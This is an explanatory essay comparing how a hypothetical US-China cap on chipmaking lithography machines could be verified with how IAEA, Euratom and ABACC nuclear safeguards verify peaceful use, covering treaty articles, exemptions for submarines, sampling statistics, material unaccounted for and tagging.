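# Verifying caps on chip production compared with verifying peaceful use under nuclear safeguards

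## Abstention, caps and the lithography case

Verification means checking whether a state keeps an agreement it has signed. Inspectors have done this for nuclear material since around 1960, under the name of safeguards, and researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have recently asked whether the same methods could check a limit on AI hardware. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of promise being checked, as two imaginary inspections show.

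In the first case, an inspector wipes a cotton cloth over the pipework of a uranium enrichment plant. The operator has declared that the plant makes only reactor fuel, with at most 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A laboratory finds particles on the cloth enriched to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. The plant is not allowed to have any uranium at that level. Once the laboratory has ruled out stray contamination, for instance from second-hand equipment, the inspector has evidence of a violation, even without knowing how much more of the material there is.

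In the second case, an inspector enters a chip factory and finds a running lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon. She works under a hypothetical agreement that lets each of two states run 100 of these machines. From seeing this one, she learns that the state has at least one. If the state has 101, they all look alike, and no particular machine is the extra one.

The first state has promised an abstention, which is an obligation not to have or do a defined thing. The second has accepted a cap, which is an agreed upper limit on something the parties may lawfully have or make. An abstention has a zero baseline, meaning that the permitted amount is zero, so a single confirmed instance is a violation.

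Nuclear safeguards combine abstention from weapons use with permission for peaceful activity. Argentina and Brazil both lawfully run power reactors and enrich uranium, but they have given up diversion to weapons, where diversion means removing declared material from its declared use. The limit of zero applies only to the amount that may leave for a weapon. A nuclear inspector therefore spends most of her days looking at permitted activity, as an inspector in a chip factory would. Some safeguards techniques already deal with large lawful flows of material, so they are the natural candidates for reuse under a cap.

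Either kind of agreement would normally start from a declaration, a state's formal account of its sites, items, material and production, which inspectors check for correctness and completeness. Correctness means that the declared figures are accurate, so that a drum listed as holding 20 kilograms of uranium does hold 20 kilograms. Completeness means that the state has declared everything it should have. This is much harder to check because it concerns places that nobody has told the inspectors about. The standard example is Iraq, where inspectors discovered in 1991 a weapons programme that had grown up alongside facilities they had been visiting regularly. Under a cap, a small error in a declared figure may do no harm if the total stays well below the limit, but one hidden factory can put a state over the limit even if every figure in its declaration is true.

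### Who inspects nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the inspectorate with the widest reach. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states count as nuclear-weapon states, and all other parties renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. The agency's inspectors, who are international civil servants, visit reactors, fuel plants and stores, compare the operators' books with their own measurements, and look for signs that a state has diverted material to weapons or left something out of its declaration. The United States and China, the two parties to the imagined lithography agreement, are both nuclear-weapon states and admit IAEA inspectors only to civil sites they have chosen to offer. Neither has therefore been subject to the full safeguards on which the agreement would be modeled.

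Six states signed the treaty creating Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957, and its members are now the member states of the European Union. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and deal directly with the companies and laboratories that hold nuclear material. They check that civil material stays in the use its holder has declared, which is a slightly different test from the IAEA's. In France, which has nuclear weapons, Euratom therefore inspects civil plants but not the weapons programme. In the member states without nuclear weapons, the IAEA inspects alongside Euratom, and the permitted quantity of weapons is zero. Those states are the European cases used in the comparison with a cap on chip production.

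The Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is the closest in form to what the United States and China would need, because two neighbours use it to check each other. The two countries created it in 1991 through an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. Both supply inspectors, who as a rule inspect the other country's plants. ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* gives its mission as verifying that all nuclear materials and facilities in both countries are used only for peaceful purposes. ABACC does this through a common accounting system that covers both programmes. A further agreement between the two states, ABACC and the IAEA has been in force since 1994.

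ABACC naturally describes itself favorably, but its chronology is useful. Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980 and exchanged information for eleven years before either regularly admitted the other's inspectors. ABACC attributes its standing to lasting political commitment, money and technical support from both governments, and to its own independence in carrying out inspections. Treaty drafters could copy only the last of these into another text.

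### Lithography and the case for limiting production

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 30 centimetres across. For each patterned layer, one tool coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. The lithography machine then projects a shrunken image of the circuit pattern onto the film, one small area at a time, until it has covered the wafer. A developing bath washes away part of the film, and other tools etch or treat the bare surface. A wafer of advanced chips goes through dozens of these rounds, returning to a lithography machine each time.

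The fineness of the pattern depends on the light. Engineers estimate the smallest printable feature as

feature size = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a factor for the quality of the process, about 0.3 in a good fab. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nanometres. The best of them keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35, and the formula then gives about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb it, so these machines work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. At the standard NA of 0.33 they reach about 12 nanometres.

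The gap between the two is narrower in practice than those figures suggest. A fab can split one layer's pattern over several DUV exposures to print finer lines than a single exposure allows, but this takes more machine time and causes more defects. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used this method to make chips of what the industry calls the 7-nanometre class without EUV. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced machines and is the only seller of EUV machines. From 2019, the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to ship one to China. An agreement that limited EUV but not DUV would still let chipmakers use the slower multiple-exposure method.

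Some proposals for AI agreements would limit how much computing power two states can add in a year by capping chip production, because there are fewer things to count at the fab than at any later point. A leading fab costs billions of dollars, takes years to build, and depends on bus-sized machines that a handful of firms supply. Finished AI chips are small and valuable, manufacturers sell them in very large numbers, and a smuggler can carry a useful quantity in a suitcase. AI models are software, which anyone with a copy can duplicate in minutes.

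Limiting production has two difficulties. It does nothing about the chips that already exist, so its effect would build up slowly, as old stock wore out or became outdated. Also, the machines that print AI chips print the processors in phones, cars and hospital scanners, so neither state could agree to a total ban. The limit would have to be a cap, whether the parties counted machines, wafers or finished chips.

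### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China have no agreement on lithography, but as of the start of December 2026 they have a set of talks on AI.

The talks took their present form at a summit in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported from a White House fact sheet that the two sides would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

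Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that for the channel to work, each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on. Such a channel carries only what a government chooses to send and involves no inspections in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

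In prepared remarks on 10 November, quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected exchanges of practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also confirmed the incident channel. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports quantities only for ordinary trade: better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and Chinese purchases over two years of at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans and 10 million tonnes of coal. These purchase commitments are minimums, whereas a production limit would set a maximum. Neither account of the speech mentions inspections or limits on chipmaking.

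Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper also reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

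The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If written down, this would be an abstention, because the permitted number of major operations started without a human involved would be zero. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Bessent did not describe a way to check it. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the same day but gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

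None of these reported outcomes concerns production limits or inspection. The existing measures on chips are export controls, which Washington imposes without needing China's consent. They restrict what China can buy or rent but do not limit American output. They may also be pushing production into China. Bessent attributed the small number of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, to China's effort to build its own supply. Trump made much the same point about chips when he told reporters that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", KJZZ reported. If that is right, a limit on Chinese production would matter more each year, and Beijing would have more reason to refuse it. At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. The two presidents expected to meet again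 in Miami in December, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls still open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times. The lithography agreement is a thought experiment for now and will probably remain one for some time.

### Evidence from a permitted activity

Whatever the politics, violations of a cap are harder to prove than violations of a ban. Inspectors can prove a violation once they have confirmed more different items than the agreement permits. One item is enough if the limit is zero, but if the limit is 100, they need 101 and must know that all 101 are different. Otherwise they might count the same machine twice, in one fab in March and in another in May.

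Under either kind of promise, proving compliance is harder than proving a violation. Each sighting raises k, but k only shows that n is at least that large. To conclude that n is within the limit, inspectors need some reason to believe they have seen all or nearly all of what exists, which is again the problem of completeness. ABACC describes its system as able to confirm that there are "no indications of diversion", which is suitably modest wording because it means only that a search found nothing. Such a search still puts pressure on a cheat, since a single find at any site could expose him. Under a cap, however, a cheat can let inspectors find many machines as long as they never complete the count.

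Negotiators could win back some of that pressure with a narrower prohibition. If the agreement banned running any machine not listed in the declaration, running one unlisted machine would be a violation, whatever the total. But the inspector would need a reliable way to tell listed machines from unlisted ones, and the rule would not help her with a listed machine that prints more wafers than its owner reports. She would have to infer the underreporting from activity that the agreement allows.

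## What the treaty texts forbid and permit

The facts an inspector has to establish depend on what the state has promised. The foreign ministers of Argentina and Brazil met in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991 and signed the text that the IAEA reproduced as *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). Both countries agreed not to test, use, manufacture, produce or acquire any nuclear explosive device, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International. The ban covers devices for any purpose, so both governments gave up the right they had earlier claimed to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals.

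### Weapons at zero, fuel without a ceiling

Five months later the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement (IAEA document INFCIRC/435), which brought in outside inspectors. Under Article 1 of the agreement (*1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991), the two states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities, "for the exclusive purpose of verifying" that none of it goes to nuclear weapons or other explosive devices.

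That phrase comes from the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA drew up for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and published in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The Euratom members without nuclear weapons gave the same undertaking in INFCIRC/193, which they signed with Euratom and the IAEA in 1973. Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1998 and did not need new inspections, because it and the IAEA agreed that the existing ones were enough. The IAEA's *An agreement by exchange of letters with the Federative Republic of Brazil* records that the Quadripartite Agreement also satisfies Brazil's safeguards obligation under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. One set of inspections can serve several treaties because the permitted number of weapons is zero under all of them.

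None of these agreements limits how much uranium a state may enrich, how far it may enrich it, or how much it may keep. The preamble to the Quadripartite Agreement refers to an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Brazil could double the capacity of its enrichment plant without breaking any rule, as long as it sent the IAEA revised design information through ABACC, including the plant's new nominal capacity. The inspectors would then have more material to check. Under Article 39 the IAEA keeps an inventory of all the safeguarded material in each country, but it has no permitted maximum to compare the total with. Under a cap on lithography, that comparison would be the main purpose of the inspections.

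The treaty also sets no limit on enrichment levels. In the imagined enrichment plant, the particles on the cloth were evidence of a violation only because the operator had declared a maximum of 5 per cent. The expectation of zero particles above that level came from the declaration rather than the treaty. If the state had declared 90 per cent, for research reactor fuel for example, the particles would have been consistent with its declaration. Governments that want a ceiling on enrichment itself have to negotiate one separately, as they did with Iran in 2015.

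The drafters also tried to keep inspections from holding back nuclear work. Article 4 of the Quadripartite Agreement requires the IAEA to avoid hampering the two countries' economic and technological development and to avoid undue interference in the running of plants. An older rule from the 1960s, reprinted in a 2026 collection of IAEA texts, bars the agency from asking a state to stop building or operating a principal nuclear facility unless the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency's work, explicitly decides otherwise. A production cap is meant to hold an industry back, so its drafters could keep the protection against interference in daily operations but not the one against hampering development. An inspectorate for lithography would at some point have to be able to report that a fab must stop.

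### What the inspectors have to show

Article 29 states the objective of safeguards in words taken from paragraph 28 of the model agreement. The objective is timely detection if "significant quantities" of nuclear material are diverted to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. No amount may lawfully go to weapons, but inspectors only have to be able to detect the diversion of a significant quantity. Some tolerance is unavoidable because of measurement error in any plant that handles tonnes of powder and liquid. Under Article 31, the IAEA's technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, with its limits of accuracy.

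Because of the words "purposes unknown", an inspector who finds a large shortage of plutonium has to show only that the material has left its peaceful use and that nobody can explain where it went. Without those words, she would have to show that it had gone into a bomb, and the state could answer that it had gone somewhere else.

Under Article 15, the Board can act if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board may then report the state to the IAEA's members and to the United Nations, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board therefore does not need proof of diversion to report a state that blocks inspections.

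A lithography agreement would need such a clause even more, because a violation of a cap is so hard to prove. The clause would also be harder to write. Inspectors can never be certain that they have found every machine, so a clause that took effect whenever they had doubts would always be in effect. The parties would have to agree on how much confidence is enough and which failures to cooperate are grounds for a report.

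### A small cap inside the agreement

Article 35 of the Quadripartite Agreement does contain a limit above zero. At ABACC's request, the IAEA must exempt small amounts of material from safeguards. The exempt total in each country may never exceed ten tonnes of natural uranium (counted together with some of the depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind), twenty tonnes of more heavily depleted uranium, twenty tonnes of thorium, or one kilogram of "special fissionable material", which here means plutonium and enriched uranium.

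That kilogram is a weighted one. If *m* is the mass of a batch of uranium in kilograms and *e* its enrichment as a fraction, the batch counts as

*m* × *e*, if *e* is 0.2 or more

*m* × 5*e*², if *e* is below 0.2 but above the natural level

Plutonium counts at its full weight. For ordinary reactor fuel at 4 per cent, the factor is 5 × 0.04², or 0.008, so 125 kilograms of fuel use up the whole one-kilogram allowance. At 90 per cent, about 1.1 kilograms use it up. The two formulas agree at 20 per cent, where five kilograms count as one, so a state gains nothing by holding material just below the line. The formulas in effect put different materials on a single scale according to how useful they would be for a weapon. Anyone capping a mixture of chipmaking machines would also have to find a single scale for them.

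The IAEA can easily track the exemption limit by adding up the exemptions it has granted, because material counts toward the limit only once the agency exempts it. A lithography agreement that allowed only listed machines could work the same way if the inspectorate itself added each machine to the list. Article 35 does not help inspectors find unlisted machines, because it limits only how much known material may go without inspection.

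### Euratom and declared use

Article 77 of the 1957 Euratom Treaty instead requires the European Commission to satisfy itself that ores, source materials and fissile materials are not diverted from the uses their users have declared. The Commission must also check that users follow the treaty's supply rules and any safeguards commitments Euratom has made to outside countries or organisations. Article 84 bars safeguards on material intended for defence once it is being specially processed for that purpose, or once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan.

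France can therefore make nuclear weapons without breaching the Euratom Treaty. But if a French company declares a batch of uranium for power reactors and uses it for something else, it must explain the change, even if the other use is harmless. The treaty allows no unexplained departures from declared use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons for Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and the IAEA is responsible for verifying the ban under INFCIRC/193. The claim that both regional systems rest on a baseline of zero weapons is therefore true for Argentina and Brazil, but in Europe it is true only for the states without nuclear weapons, and only because the Non-Proliferation Treaty adds the ban.

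The United Kingdom, which belonged to Euratom from 1973 until 2020, shows that the legal differences between nuclear-weapon and non-weapon states need not much affect an inspector's daily work. As a nuclear-weapon state, it could not use the same text as Germany. It had a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA that let it exclude material on national security grounds. The European Commission (1979) said it had looked for "a completely new formula" for the British text after long and difficult discussions with the IAEA. The resulting rules and methods were entirely different on paper from those for the non-weapon states, but the Commission expected them to produce the same practical results.

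If the Commission was right, inspectors in British and German fuel plants would have done much the same work with the same instruments, but could have drawn different conclusions. A clean result in Germany supported the claim that the country had diverted nothing to weapons, while one in Britain showed only that the civil material under inspection was where it should be, and had no bearing on the number of warheads. Safeguards methods can thus be used fairly easily to verify a different kind of promise, but the conclusions they support have to be worked out again. The United States and China would start from the same position as Britain and France, since each has a military sector it would want to keep closed.

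### Submarines

The agreement that Argentina and Brazil reached in Guadalajara leaves them one military use of nuclear energy, propulsion. It does not limit the right to use nuclear energy to propel vehicles, including submarines, and it classes propulsion as a peaceful application.

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement also lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military activity that the treaty does not ban, such as powering submarines, if the state promises not to use the material for weapons. In September 2026 South Korea notified the IAEA that it intended to start consultations under Article 14 of its own agreement, the matching provision, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

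The equivalent provision in the Quadripartite Agreement, which covers Argentina and Brazil, is Article 13, and Brazil values the difference in wording. The model agreement covers material in all *peaceful* nuclear activities, so material in a warship is outside safeguards while it stays there. The Quadripartite Agreement covers material in all nuclear activities, so submarine fuel remains under the agreement, but "special procedures" replace the usual ones while the fuel is in use.

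How much the difference matters depends on what the special procedures turn out to be. Under Article 13, the IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material under these procedures in the country, and must know about any exports of it. The normal rules apply again as soon as the material returns to an ordinary nuclear activity. But the arrangement can cover only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and it cannot give the IAEA power to approve the activity or access to classified knowledge of it. There is no limit on how much fuel a state may place under the procedures.

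Older commitments narrow the exception. Before 1991, both countries had bought nuclear items under agreements that banned any military use, not only weapons. Article 23 keeps those commitments in force, and Article 13 requires the state to confirm that its submarine fuel does not conflict with them. Two identical kilograms of uranium can therefore have different permitted uses depending on where they came from, so someone has to track the origin of each.

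Brazil is trying to put Article 13 into practice. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to start discussions and submitted a proposal the following May. In late 2022 the agency visited the facilities involved and presented its own concept. Four more meetings followed between May 2023 and November 2024, mostly about a land-based prototype of the reactor. Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA worked out a way for inspectors to check the building against its declared design without seeing sensitive details, and tested it there in September 2024. Once the whole arrangement is ready, the IAEA's Director General will send it to the Board "for appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the Board must approve it. Australia, which is seeking an arrangement for its own submarines, supported this route and opposed any parallel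 process in its statement to the Board, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

The two sides have still not finished. Japan's statement to the IAEA Board of Governors in November 2025 acknowledged that the technical discussions had accelerated (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). In March 2026, however, the discussions had no deadline, according to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear* (2026). One solution that some at the IAEA favour is for Brazil to accept an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. In the same article, Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who heads the navy's nuclear development, opposed this and said Brazil could not negotiate over anything that compromised its defence.

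Brazil (2026) took a similar position in May at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its delegation called additional protocols voluntary and said that the submarine would carry conventional arms, run on low-enriched uranium and pose no proliferation risk. The last claim is too strong. Low-enriched uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb, but the category includes enrichment up to 20 per cent, and reaching that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons grade. By November no country had concluded an arrangement of this kind, and Brazil and Australia were still in talks with the IAEA, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

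The talks have lasted about five years, partly because secret equipment is difficult to inspect and partly because Brazil has had little reason to hurry. The admiral expected the submarine to launch in 2037, but *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reported in September that the date had moved back another year and that the navy wanted $194 million more annually.

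### Exemptions under a cap

The US and China would probably both ask for something like Article 84 or Article 13 to cover fabs that make chips for their armed forces. An exemption does more damage to a cap than to an abstention. If Brazil puts fuel into a submarine, inspectors lose sight of that fuel, but they can still reach a conclusion about the rest. Under a cap the exempt part belongs to the sum. Let *V* be the number of machines that inspectors have verified in civil fabs and *E* the number in exempt military ones. The state complies if

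*V* + *E* ≤ *N*

where *N* is the limit. With a limit of 100, 80 machines verified and 15 reported from military sites, the total is 95. If the true military figure is 25, the total is 105, and perfect work in the civil fabs would not have revealed it.

Brazil's submarine program suggests a partial remedy. The fuel will come from Brazilian plants that are all under safeguards, so inspectors can measure it before it is loaded into the vessel. Inspectors could likewise count lithography machines as they enter and leave a military fab. They would then know *E* without entering the building, but only if they had counted every machine, and they would miss any installed before the agreement or built in secret. This count is enough for a cap on machines but not for a cap on wafers or chips, because output depends on what happens inside the fab.

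### Three forms of rule

The treaty provisions and the chip production cap, which does not yet exist, can be grouped by the form of the rule. That form determines what one confirmed observation can establish and how much the state must reveal.

| Form of rule | Example | What one observation can establish | What the state must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such item | No nuclear explosive devices in Argentina or Brazil | One device proves a violation | Little about lawful stocks, but it must give access to places where the item could be |
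| No such use | No civil uranium diverted to weapons | One batch in a forbidden use proves a violation; a batch in a store proves nothing without its records | The quantity, location, movements and purpose of all material under the rule |
| No more than *N* | At most 100 lithography machines | One machine shows that the total is at least one | Every machine, including those at exempt sites |

A ban on an item is the easiest kind to enforce because inspectors don't have to determine what the owner meant to do with it. The Guadalajara ban included civil explosions, so inspectors who found a nuclear device would not have to consider a claim that it was meant for digging a canal. This approach works only if no version of the item is lawful, and each country allows some lithography machines.

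Rules about use allow the item itself, so checking compliance requires knowing what was done with it. Inspectors seldom see a diversion happen, so they usually infer one from a shortage or a broken seal. The US and China could write a rule about use for chips, for example that no fab on a certain list may make AI processors. An inspector could then prove a violation with a single wafer, but she would have to recognise what was on it, and firms guard chip designs very closely.

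Verifying a numerical limit requires less information about each item than verifying peaceful use does, but it requires a complete count. An inspector would have to know about every chipmaking machine, though not what it prints. Article 7 of the Quadripartite Agreement lets the IAEA require only the minimum information consistent with its task. A cap could keep that principle, but the minimum would be much larger, since a complete count of a country's machines reveals a lot about its industrial capacity. The same article lets a state have inspectors examine sensitive design documents on its own premises without taking copies, which would suit chip companies well enough.

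Keeping the total confidential is harder. The IAEA must not share what it learns with other states, and it can report that it found no diversion without disclosing the size of a stockpile. An independent inspectorate for lithography could also keep its findings confidential and report only whether each side was within the limit. If the US and China inspected each other directly, as the US and Russia did under the New START arms treaty, each government would learn the other's figures.

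## The statistics of testing for zero and testing against a limit

Inspectors seldom have the time or the right to check everything, so they rely on samples and measurements. These can lead them to accuse a state that has kept its promise (a false alarm) or to clear one that has broken it. The mathematics of these two errors differs between a ban and a cap.

### Searching for one forbidden item

Suppose a country has 100 sites where a banned activity could take place. It is going on at five of them, and inspectors visit 20 sites picked at random. They miss the violation only if all five guilty sites are among the 80 they skip. For one guilty site, the chance of that is 80 in 100. If it escapes, 79 of the other 99 sites are also going unvisited, so the chance for the next one is 79 in 99, and so on:

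80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The chance of finding at least one guilty site is therefore about 0.68. If there are *N* sites, *r* of them in violation, and inspectors visit *n*, the general formula is

chance of detection = 1 − C(*N* − *r*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no guilty site.

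If a state is honest, *r* is zero and the formula gives zero however many sites the inspectors visit. Sampling alone therefore cannot cause a false alarm. A false alarm can happen only if an inspector misreads what she finds, for example by mistaking stray contamination for evidence of enrichment.

Detecting small violations takes far more visits. Inspectors would have to visit 45 of the 100 sites for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of five in violation, and 95 sites if only one were in violation. If inspectors recognise only four in five of the violations they see, the 0.68 chance of detection falls to about 0.59.

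The IAEA uses an approximation to this formula to decide how many containers of nuclear material to measure. In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA gives the sample size as

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

where β is the chance of a miss that inspectors will tolerate and *D* is the number of containers a state would have to empty to get the amount of concern. Take a store with 200 containers of 2 kilograms of plutonium each, and let the amount of concern be 8 kilograms, so that *D* is 4. Inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one emptied container must measure 88 of them. For 50 per cent they need 32, and for 20 per cent only 11. The IAEA commonly uses all three levels, which it calls high, medium and low.

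### Measuring a total against a limit

Under a cap of 100,000 wafers a year, an inspector who finds one wafer learns almost nothing about whether the cap has been exceeded. She needs to estimate the year's total, and her estimate will have some error. The standard error, σ, measures the typical size of that error. If the errors are normally distributed, about two-thirds of estimates fall within one σ of the true total and about 95 per cent fall within two. This example assumes that σ is 2,000 wafers.

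Suppose an honest state makes exactly 100,000 wafers, which is the limit. Half of all estimates will come out above the limit by chance, so the inspector cannot report every figure that exceeds it. Only 5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645σ above its centre, so if she accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of years, she should raise the alarm at 100,000 + 1.645σ, or 103,290 wafers.

Now consider a cheat. For the estimate to land above 103,290 in 95 per cent of years, true production has to be another 1.645σ higher, at 106,580. The smallest excess that she can detect reliably is

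1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ ≈ 6,580 wafers

A state that makes 103,290 wafers in a year has a 50 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. A state that makes 101,000 has also broken the agreement, but its chance of setting off the alarm is only about 13 per cent.

Five per cent is a high rate of false alarms for a treaty. An honest state that always produced exactly at the limit would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false accusation in ten years. The IAEA generally sets the rate for its accounting tests at a value such as 1 per cent. The inspector could use 1 per cent here too, but the smallest reliably detectable excess would grow to about 7,940 wafers.

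The honest state can reduce its risk of a false alarm by staying below the cap. At 97,000 wafers, that risk is under 0.1 per cent in any year. A state under a weapons ban cannot do the same, because its limit is already zero.

Negotiators could also reverse the burden of proof and require the inspector to be confident that production is below the limit. She would then pass a state only if her estimate came out under 96,710 wafers, and a state that wanted to pass in 95 per cent of years would have to hold production to 93,420. The gap between that level and the limit is still 6,580 wafers, and only better measurement would narrow it, but under this rule an honest state has to give up that much output.

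### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have run tests of this kind for decades, even though the permitted quantity of weapons is zero. They can count the fuel assemblies at a reactor, and if one is missing the count is short by one. In a plant that handles powders and liquids they have to weigh, sample and calculate. At the end of each accounting period they work out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

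MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 and closes with 530, its MUF is 20 kilograms. The difference may come from theft, residue in the pipes or measurement error. The IAEA expects a MUF of zero where the material comes as countable items. In bulk plants it expects a nonzero MUF, which can be negative if the plant measures more material than its records account for.

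Inspectors combine the errors of all the measurements into a standard error, σMUF. They then check whether the MUF is close enough to zero, usually within two or three σMUF, to be consistent with no loss. The test has the same form as the one for wafers, with a limit of zero.

It works badly in a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's international standard for closing a plutonium balance at such a plant, set in the 1970s, is a standard error of 1 per cent, though a modern plant may do better. If the error is 1 per cent of the yearly flow, σMUF is about 80 kilograms, and the smallest loss that inspectors can detect reliably is 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kilograms.

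Inspectors would like to detect a far smaller amount, one significant quantity, which is roughly enough for a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium, which allows for losses in processing. For uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further. The 263 kilograms of plutonium are therefore about 33 significant quantities. If one significant quantity went missing, the yearly balance would have about a 6 per cent chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5 per cent if nothing were missing. To detect 8 kilograms reliably, inspectors would need a standard error of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of the flow.

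| | Plutonium plant | Capped chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly flow | 8,000 kg | 100,000 wafers |
| Standard error | 80 kg (1%) | 2,000 wafers (2%) |
| Smallest reliably detectable loss or excess | 263 kg | 6,580 wafers |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg | For the parties to decide |

The IAEA's term for hiding a theft inside this measurement error is "diversion into MUF". The operator keeps honest books and hopes the loss will pass for measurement error. The operator can instead falsify the books so that they balance, and inspectors then have to remeasure the containers themselves to detect the theft. A chipmaker under a cap could try either method.

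Safeguards at a large plant therefore cannot depend on accountancy alone. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, and they may be present continuously where there is a lot of plutonium. Many of these measures restore a zero baseline by checking for events that should never happen. No plutonium should leave through an emergency exit, for example, so a camera there needs to record only one container going out to reveal a problem. A fab over its limit can send the excess wafers out through the main gate with the permitted ones, so a recording of a shipment would not by itself reveal a violation.

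Inspectors also have to detect a loss before the missing material can be used in a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Pure plutonium compounds would take one to three weeks, spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. An annual material balance is too slow for most of these. The inspection goal for a plant therefore has two parts. The quantity part covers losses over the whole accounting period. The timeliness part covers the sudden removal of a significant quantity and requires checks between balances.

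Random measurement errors tend to cancel over time, but the IAEA warns that systematic ones, such as those from a scale that always reads low, do not. Suppose a state exceeds the wafer cap by the same amount every year for five years. If each year's error is independent, the standard error of the five-year total is 2,000 × √5, or about 4,470 wafers, and inspectors can reliably detect an excess of about 2,940 a year. If the same bias affects every year, the smallest excess they can reliably detect is still 6,580 a year, the same as after one year.

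### Tags

If a cap comes with a ban on unlisted items, inspectors can test for zero unlisted items, but they need a way to recognise the listed ones. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) describes a method for mobile missiles, which are much harder to count from satellites than missiles in silos. The parties make exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons, and fix one to an essential part of each weapon. A single untagged weapon is then evidence of a violation, even if inspectors don't know the total number of weapons.

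Tags also deal with double counting. In an example from Fetter and Garwin, inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. With tags, the inspectors can check each missile for a tag where they find it, and they don't need to know whether the state has 120 missiles or is moving the same 50 around.

The calculation is again that of a search. If a share *f* of all items has no tag and inspectors see *n* of them at random, the chance that they see at least one untagged item is

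1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

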